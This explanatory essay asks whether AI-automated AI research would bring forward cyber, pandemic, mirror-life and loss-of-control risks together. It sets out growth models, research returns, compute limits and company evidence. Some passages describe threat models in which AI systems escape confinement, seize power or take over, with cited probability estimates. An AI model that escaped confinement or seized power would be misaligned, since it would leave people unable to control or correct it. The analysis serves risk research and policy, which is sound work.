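# Would recursive self-improvement bring all catastrophic risks forward together, and what would that mean for priorities among them?

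## The claim and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Many researchers think such a loop could sharply speed up AI progress, and that the speed-up could spread to the rest of science and technology. This might bring new medicines decades early, but it might also bring forward several catastrophic dangers, including engineered pandemics, large-scale cyberattacks, mirror-image organisms and AI systems that people cannot control.

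In September 2026, twenty-two researchers argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that an explosive speed-up in AI could "dramatically bring forward" the risks of advanced AI, including biological and cyber attacks, labour market disruption and loss of control over AI systems. They called the evidence preliminary. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who work at companies that are automating AI R&D.

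A speed-up that multiplied every risk by the same factor would not change the ranking of the risks. Whether priorities should change therefore depends on whether some dangers or defences would speed up more than others.

### Terms

Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" more strictly. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Nobody claims to have reached that point. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote in a post that the technology site Stuff quotes, adding that it is "not inevitable". Under the looser definition, self-improvement comes in degrees and has already begun, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan and colleagues report, while people still direct the work. The boundary between routine AI development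 and recursive self-improvement is unsettled. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to tell them apart and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The looser sense is more useful here because progress could speed up well before AI research stops involving people.

The loop might cause an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant. They concentrate on this kind because AI systems are improving quickly at the research that yields software advances, and because a developer can put a better system to work almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Whether the loop accelerates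 or fades depends largely on the returns to research effort, a measure of how the growth of automated research labour compares with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress generally, not just in AI. The term comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who think abundant AI research labour could deliver a century of progress in a decade.

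*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

### The four dangers

A large-scale cyberattack disables or takes over computer systems that very many people depend on, such as power grids, hospitals or payment networks. AI can help an attacker find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Defenders can use the same AI capabilities to find the flaws first and fix them.

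An engineered pandemic starts when someone releases a pathogen that has been built or altered, on purpose or by accident. In Chin's account of deliberate misuse, the hazard is a model with the relevant weapons capabilities, the event is the release of the pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a synthetic pathogen could be worse because a designer could make it spread faster, resist treatment and lie dormant for longer.

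Mirror life means organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has built one yet. The fear is that natural immune systems could do little to fight mirror bacteria. Chan and colleagues don't include mirror life in their list of risks, but it falls under the wider claim about technology in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse name atom-by-atom manufacturing as a possible route to mirror bacteria, and Chan and colleagues list the same technology among the benefits that an intelligence explosion could bring early.

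Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. It could happen suddenly, if systems break out of their confinement, or gradually, as people hand over more decisions. Chin counts these as separate risks. AI is both the danger here and the cause of the speed-up, so a faster research loop affects this risk directly, without depending on a laboratory or weapon.

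### From one danger to several

The earliest versions of the idea considered only one catastrophic risk, loss of control. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote in a 1959 report that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. His better-known 1966 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

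Yudkowsky (2008) brought the argument into the study of catastrophe with a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, published in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Recursive self-improvement was his main reason for thinking that an AI might gain intelligence extremely fast. He added that a powerful enough AI might quickly develop molecular nanotechnology, so his argument included dangerous technology as a tool the AI could use. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) continues this line of argument. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger summarize the model that Bostrom and Yudkowsky share, in which AI grows steadily more powerful until one system crosses the threshold of self-improvement, surpasses every rival by orders of magnitude and in effect becomes a world government.

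Turchin and Denkenberger's classification spreads the risks across levels of AI power, with a different kind of catastrophe dominating at each. With narrow AI, which is strong in only one domain, the main dangers are bioterrorism and adaptive computer viruses. With AI slightly above human level, the main danger is its struggle to escape confinement and seize power. With AI that already rules, it is the damage done by badly chosen goals. They expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving system and the moment when an AI achieves global power. They also wrote that the threat from AI-equipped computer viruses grows if superintelligence comes *late*, provided that hardware capable of harming people has spread across the world by then, which suggests that faster progress is not always worse.

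In a March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued against a different view, that everything depends on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit human interests. In their view, AI takeover would be one of many "grand challenges" that a technology explosion would raise in quick succession, along with new weapons, seizures of power, and disputes over the moral standing of digital minds. Eighteen months later, Chan and colleagues presented this broader claim to policymakers, with new evidence on automation.

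The older form of the claim persists alongside the newer one. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, centred his 2026 Hinton Lectures on AI takeover. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Someone who accepts that figure may well consider the other dangers secondary, however much they accelerate.

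### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the case for changing priorities runs as follows.

1. Automated research speeds up AI progress.
2. Faster AI progress speeds up the technologies behind each danger.
3. Defences and institutions speed up less than the dangers do.
4. So the risks arrive together, and people have less time to prepare for them.
5. So priorities among the risks should change.

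The first three steps are claims about how the world works. The last two are inferences, and each needs support beyond the steps before it.

The growth model of MacAskill and Moorhouse provides the strongest support for premise 2. They estimate that a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year, and they expect AI labour to grow faster than that even in their conservative scenario. But they expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computational biology, where researchers can reason or simulate, advancing much faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues go further in their caveats and allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

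MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a thought experiment for premise 3. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had unfolded ten times faster while people thought at their normal speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Equivalently, events could keep their real dates while everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The missiles are no more destructive in either version, but people have less time to deliberate as events unfold. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been riskier.

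The thought experiment makes a good case about human decisions but a weaker one about defences in general, because some defences are themselves technologies. Chan and colleagues accept this for fields that are mostly digital. In cybersecurity, they think, AI could speed up defence as much as attack, so that neither falls behind. They see a mismatch in biology, because a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another. Chan and colleagues endorse the overall warning, but their account makes premise 3 look plausible for pandemics and doubtful for cyberattacks.

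Premise 4 may not follow, even if the premises before it are true. Chan and colleagues themselves note that AI systems could become superhuman at cyber operations and mathematics long before they are superhuman in general. In that case the dangers would come one after another, and society would have more time to respond to the later ones.

Premise 5 is not in their paper. Their three recommendations are to obtain visibility into automated AI research, to develop ways of steering and constraining an explosion, and to prepare for its effects. These apply across the dangers without ranking them. Ranking the dangers requires a further argument, and MacAskill and Moorhouse identify the obstacle to it: if every process in history sped up uniformly, the same events would happen, only faster.

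The next section, *How automated AI research could speed up AI progress*, covers premise 1. *Why faster AI would not speed up every field equally* covers the general case for and against premise 2. The sections on cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, mirror life and loss of control then test premises 2 and 3 for each danger. *When a danger that arrives sooner is also larger* covers premise 4, and the sections on slowing AI research and on dividing effort among the dangers cover premise 5.

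### Three meanings of "together"

"The risks accelerate together" can mean that every risk comes sooner, or that every risk comes sooner by the same factor. It can also mean that every risk becomes larger, so that catastrophe is more likely or more severe over the whole period and not just in a given year.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three differ. Suppose each danger carries a 1% chance of catastrophe for every year of its vulnerability window, the time between the danger's arrival and that of an adequate defence.

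| | Ordinary pace | With the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber danger arrives | year 4 | year 2 |
| Cyber defence arrives | year 6 | year 3 |
| Total chance of cyber catastrophe | about 2% | about 1% |
| Mirror-life danger arrives | year 20 | year 15 |
| Mirror-life defence arrives | year 30 | year 25 |
| Total chance of mirror-life catastrophe | about 10% | about 10% |

Both dangers arrive sooner, the cyber danger in half the time and mirror life in three quarters of the time. They still arrive thirteen years apart. Neither danger becomes larger, because one window shrinks and the other stays the same length.

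The literature does not always keep these meanings separate. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could significantly increase the risks from advanced AI, and the first way they give is that it could bring those risks forward, leaving less time to avoid them or adapt to them. Earlier arrival may well increase biological risks, but by their own account of cyber defence, it need not increase every risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the risk of global catastrophe *per year* for many years, but they decline to say that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the ordinary pace. Their two positions are compatible, because the same total risk spread over fewer years means a higher risk in each year.

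Each meaning supports a different response. If every risk merely comes sooner, it makes sense to start preparing earlier, especially on defences that take years to build. If every risk becomes larger, there is a case for spending more to reduce all of them, or for slowing the research that drives them. If the risks and the defences against them all speed up by the same factor, the speed-up gives no reason to move effort from one risk to another, as it could if the factors differed.

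## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

AI companies make progress by combining researchers, chips and data. The feedback loop starts when AI systems take over part of the researchers' work. A better system can do more of that work, and do it faster, which in effect gives the company a larger research staff. That staff finds better algorithms, writes faster code and produces better training data, all of which go into the next system. That system can start work on the same chips as soon as it is ready. Older technologies also fed back into their own development, as when better chips ran better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work the technology itself would do.

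Automation could give an AI company the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produce about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that the company would devote all of this capacity to research, leaving none for its customers.

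### The returns to research effort

A larger staff doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues describe the contest between the two with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is effective research labour and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour raises that speed. Doubling labour doubles the speed if λ is 1, but the gain is smaller if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

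Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting E = kA, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller than β, the rate falls and progress fades. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

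At exactly r = 1, software improves exponentially at a steady rate. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses such an equation, with capability growing in proportion to itself, and acknowledges that it assumes away slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines r differently, as the exponent 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values above and below it generally differ.

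The step from A to E is solid when software gets cheaper to run, because the company can run more copies. It is weaker when software gets smarter, because Chan and colleagues then have to assume that gains in ability convert one for one into extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

Their worked example takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The rest follows by arithmetic:

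| Doubling | Length of this doubling | Total time elapsed | Software quality, relative to the start | Growth rate, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2× | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8× | 2.3× |
| 6th | 1.1 months | 15 months | 64× | 5× |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 512× | 11× |

Progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. After ten months, progress is only a little more than twice as fast as today, which a company might attribute to a good year.

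The example also requires r to hold steady while software becomes several hundred times better. If r held steady forever, the doubling times would shrink so fast that software quality would reach infinity before month 19. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually drop below 1, as progress meets computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

The λ of 1.40 looks high. It means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed of research, whereas the standard form of the model, as Ord sets it out, caps λ at 1. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same only lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

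### How well anyone knows r

The values of λ and β are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, each of which should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from about 0.7 to 2.1 for one subfield, from 0.4 to 2.7 for another and from 1.1 to 3.2 for the last. The first two include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The data therefore favour acceleration after full automation but are far from establishing it.

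There is good reason to think these estimates are too high. They come from years in which companies were also rapidly buying more chips, and some software advances help only when a company has many chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used in training. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. This bias matters for a software-driven intelligence explosion because the company would have few new chips to train with.

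Other omissions could instead make the projected speedup too small. Most estimates of r count only advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out gains from later training and from better tools for AI systems to use. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to having more researchers, but many mediocre researchers may never produce what one brilliant researcher can. If so, smarter systems would speed up progress more than these estimates imply.

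Some of the errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in a field, which is inaccurate if neighbouring fields contributed and grew at a different rate. Economists have tested models of this type on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

### What could hold the loop back

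Even with r above 1, a shortage of chips could limit the loop, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If labour and chips are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, a million new automated researchers sharing the existing chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If labour and chips are substitutes, extra labour can partly make up for the shortage, for instance through better-designed experiments or trials on small models.

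Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies' mix of staff and compute changed as prices changed, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and an explosion would need ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves. Then an unchanging human staff could cause an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

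In these estimates, labour and compute are either substitutes or complements, depending on how compute is measured. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which makes the two clear substitutes. But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw compute gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

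Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, attributes 90% of the company's research and development compute that year to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio was constant, σ would be unchanged, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could distort both estimates. More observations of this kind probably won't settle the dispute, which is about whether small experiments reveal what works at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it.

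Data is another possible limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the stock of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have found a way around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt problems, check which attempts succeed and learn from the results. AI research suits the same method because an AI agent can change a training procedure, run it and measure whether the new model is better. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, much of the past gain came from steps a company can take only once, such as filtering out bad text. But AI could also help build new training exercises.

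Some research tasks may resist automation. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and left the other 10% untouched, the work as a whole would go only ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as the company's model Claude wrote more of the code. A similar limit applies within software. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a routine already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, perfecting it can only double its speed. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at improving and progress then slows to the pace of everything else.

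Whether tasks that only people can do stop the self-improvement loop depends on how quickly their share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI labour on the same chips, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in this model are complements, so extra copies of a system can't make up for work that still needs a person, and the loop continues only if capability keeps rising too. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they matter.

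Finally, research takes time even when labour is free. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*, and he argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, as though every discovery enlarged the workforce immediately. Ord replaces it with discrete steps, in which each system works for a while before its successor takes over. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before that date. Any minimum generation time rules this out, however large the gain from each generation, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

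He thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Designing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips takes decades, while designing better pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools) in seconds, but that affects only a small part of the system and the gains soon run out. He finds it plausible that progress will accelerate as machine work replaces human work, settle into a steady exponential at a much higher rate once generation times stop falling, and then level off.

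This makes the end of the worked example look doubtful. By the ninth doubling, software quality doubles in about two weeks. To keep up, a company that needed three months per generation would have to make each generation about 64 times better than the last. It could also improve a single model repeatedly after pretraining, or train more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. The early doublings in the table are easier to achieve. They take two or three months each, which is only modestly faster than today, and a company with three-month generations could manage that.

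### Whether the loop has begun

AI systems wrote over 80% of the code approved at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" about 1% of its AI research and development in early 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

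The systems are also improving at the less mechanical parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and that fifteen months later they had effectively mastered it. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared human and AI decisions about what to do next in a research project, the Claude models of 2025 won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. Clear gaps remain. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

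None of this shows how much faster research is going. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

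Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eightfold. If Redwood's guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to double speed. The error seems more likely to lie in the fourfold figure, which relies on self-reports from people who enjoy their tools.

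Cunningham and colleagues make the most careful attempt to determine whether the loop can sustain itself. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, each point must increase research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more human staff or chips. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research effort goes with about a 1% increase in efficiency. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so gaining one point takes about 15% more research (1/0.065).

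The actual return appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI in engineering. A fourfold gain over those 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

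That conclusion could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. But one estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did. The loop seems to be operating but probably falls short of sustaining itself, by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

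The sceptical case is that AI has helped researchers without changing the pace of AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that researchers have become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He regards an upward bend in benchmark results as the clearest possible sign of one. Epoch finds such a bend in its index but dates it to early 2024, a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so automated coding didn't cause it. Todd also warns that an unusually good result on long tasks may reflect a one-off increase in training compute.

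Forecasters tend to expect automation sooner than they expect an explosion. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines chips with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. These forecasts are compatible, since a system could build its successor while r remained below 1.

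An explosion might be hard to recognise even when it is near. Ord shows that a capability measure could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and continue in that pattern indefinitely without reaching a singularity, although many readers of the economic models would infer that one was near. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a version of the feedback model in which improvements arrive at random. They find that, as the explosion approaches, uncertainty about the time remaining does not vanish as a proportion of that time, even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model.

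Real observers know much less than that. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord would also have the companies report their generation times.

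## Why faster AI would not speed up every field equally

AI systems that can do AI research could probably do other research too. A company or government could use them in chemistry, materials or virology, which would in effect add researchers to those fields. How much this speeds up a field depends on how quickly its new ideas get harder to find, and on how much of the work is thinking rather than growing cells, building equipment or waiting for results.

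### A century of progress in a decade

For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use an equation of the same form as the one for AI software:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured by productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, measured by the number of researchers, and α is a constant. With λ set at 3/4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 68%. With β set at 2.4, once technology is twice as good, the same researchers improve it at less than a fifth of the previous rate. The value of β comes from economic data for 1930 to 2015, but it depends on λ, which is an assumption.

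For technology in general, the ratio λ/β is about 0.31, far below the threshold of 1 that AI software may exceed. Technological progress in general therefore can't become explosive through its own feedback, so the growth of AI has to keep supplying the extra researchers.

Research effort now grows by about 4% a year, which in this model raises productivity by 1.25% a year. Over a century, that makes productivity about 3.5 times higher. Fitting that century of progress into a decade means going ten times faster. Reaching that pace immediately takes 10^(4/3), or about 21.5, times as many researchers. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times faster, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620, which is the basis for MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600-fold estimate.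 If effort instead doubles every year, without the initial jump, it grows about 1,000-fold over the decade.

They expect AI to supply far more than that, even without recursive self-improvement. Their conservative scenario begins when AI does as much research as all human researchers combined. From then on, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run AI systems doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold each year and about ten-million-fold over the decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate. (A later passage puts the low end at ten-billion-fold, but the argument works with the lower figure.)

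In their aggressive scenario, which includes a feedback loop and faster growth in computing power, research effort grows 25-fold each year. Since 25 is 5 squared, the exponential growth rate is twice that of fivefold annual growth, and in this model the long-run pace of technological progress also doubles. The feedback loop strengthens the technology explosion and could make it start sooner, but the explosion doesn't require it. So someone who thinks the returns to AI research are too low for an intelligence explosion can still expect a technology explosion, provided AI systems eventually match human researchers.

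### Laboratories in the equation

So far the model treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this by splitting research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P, which include laboratory equipment and manual work:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is labour's share of research spending, which the US National Science Foundation puts at about 70%. This may overstate the share of cognitive labour, since it includes the wages of technicians who spend the day at the bench. If physical inputs don't grow, a 620-fold rise in research effort requires 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000 times as much cognitive labour. If research effort must rise 1,000-fold, the figure is about 19,000. Both are far below ten million, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

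This result depends heavily on the form of the equation. With these exponents, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher assumption, on which AI researchers first use up the tasks they can do in parallel and must do the rest in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.7 times the current pace. A ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and the hundred-trillion-fold growth of their aggressive scenario makes it only about 25 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

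### Rate-limiting steps

A rate-limiting step is the part of a project that AI cannot speed up much and that therefore sets how fast the whole can go. Amdahl's law, which limits automated AI research too, gives the size of the effect for any project. If thinking takes up a share p of a project that lasts T years, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the project takes

T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. If 95% of the work is thinking, that part shrinks from nine and a half years to about five weeks, while the rest still takes half a year, so the project takes about seven months. If only half of the work is thinking, the project takes about five years. The table adds cases in which physical work also speeds up. All the numbers are illustrative.

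| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 100× faster | Physical work also 5× faster | Physical work also 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 months | 2.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 70% | 3.1 years | 8 months | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 13 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 9 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 months |

If the thinking were 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times, the 95% project would finish only a month sooner, and the 50% project about sixteen days sooner. Once thinking is fast, further advances in AI shorten laboratory work only if they change how people do it.

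Amdahl's law and the MacAskill–Moorhouse model give very different results for a project that is 70% thinking. Under Amdahl's law, the project can never go more than 3.3 times as fast while the physical part takes as long as before, so a tenfold speed-up is impossible. In the MacAskill–Moorhouse model, a large enough number of AI researchers can achieve it. The 70% is a share of time in Amdahl's law and a share of spending in the model, but the results differ mainly because researchers in the model can always replace some experiments with more thought, while under Amdahl's law every experiment in the original plan still has to happen.

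*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI. It argues that whatever is new about a task is hard to speed up, because AI removes incidental difficulty but leaves essential difficulty. If that's right, even purely digital projects contain a slow part. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law (1988), which says that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Something similar could happen with dangerous research. A project might still take five years, but if AI let a hundred groups attempt it instead of one, someone would be much more likely to succeed.

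### How far intelligence can replace experiments

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists do for labour or land. A field that is short of something else may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence would help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

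Amodei thinks AI could still add a lot despite such limits. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and slow experiments do not explain most of that delay.

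This is better evidence about dangers than the economy-wide model, because it concerns a particular field and how people in it work. An obvious weakness is that Amodei picked discoveries that succeeded, and an idea that looks overdue in hindsight may have had hundreds of alternatives that only experiments could rule out. Finding a tool is also only part of a project. Someone who wants to build an organism with it still has to grow cells, which Amodei himself writes can take days or weeks with no obvious way to speed it up.

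### Where the four dangers fall

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the worry about slow experiments partly by noting that overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could together deliver a century's worth of development. They add that averaging is not quite straightforward, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. This is a fair defence of their headline claim, but it doesn't support premise 2, that faster AI speeds up the technologies behind *each* danger. A century's worth of progress on average could include several centuries' worth in software and hardly any in the construction of organisms.

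Cyberattacks lie closest to the digital end of the scale. People find flaws in programs, write code to exploit them and do most of the testing on computers. The research that could lead to loss of control is also digital, but AI companies have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. Under Amdahl's law, that waiting limits the overall speedup, just as physical labour does in other fields.

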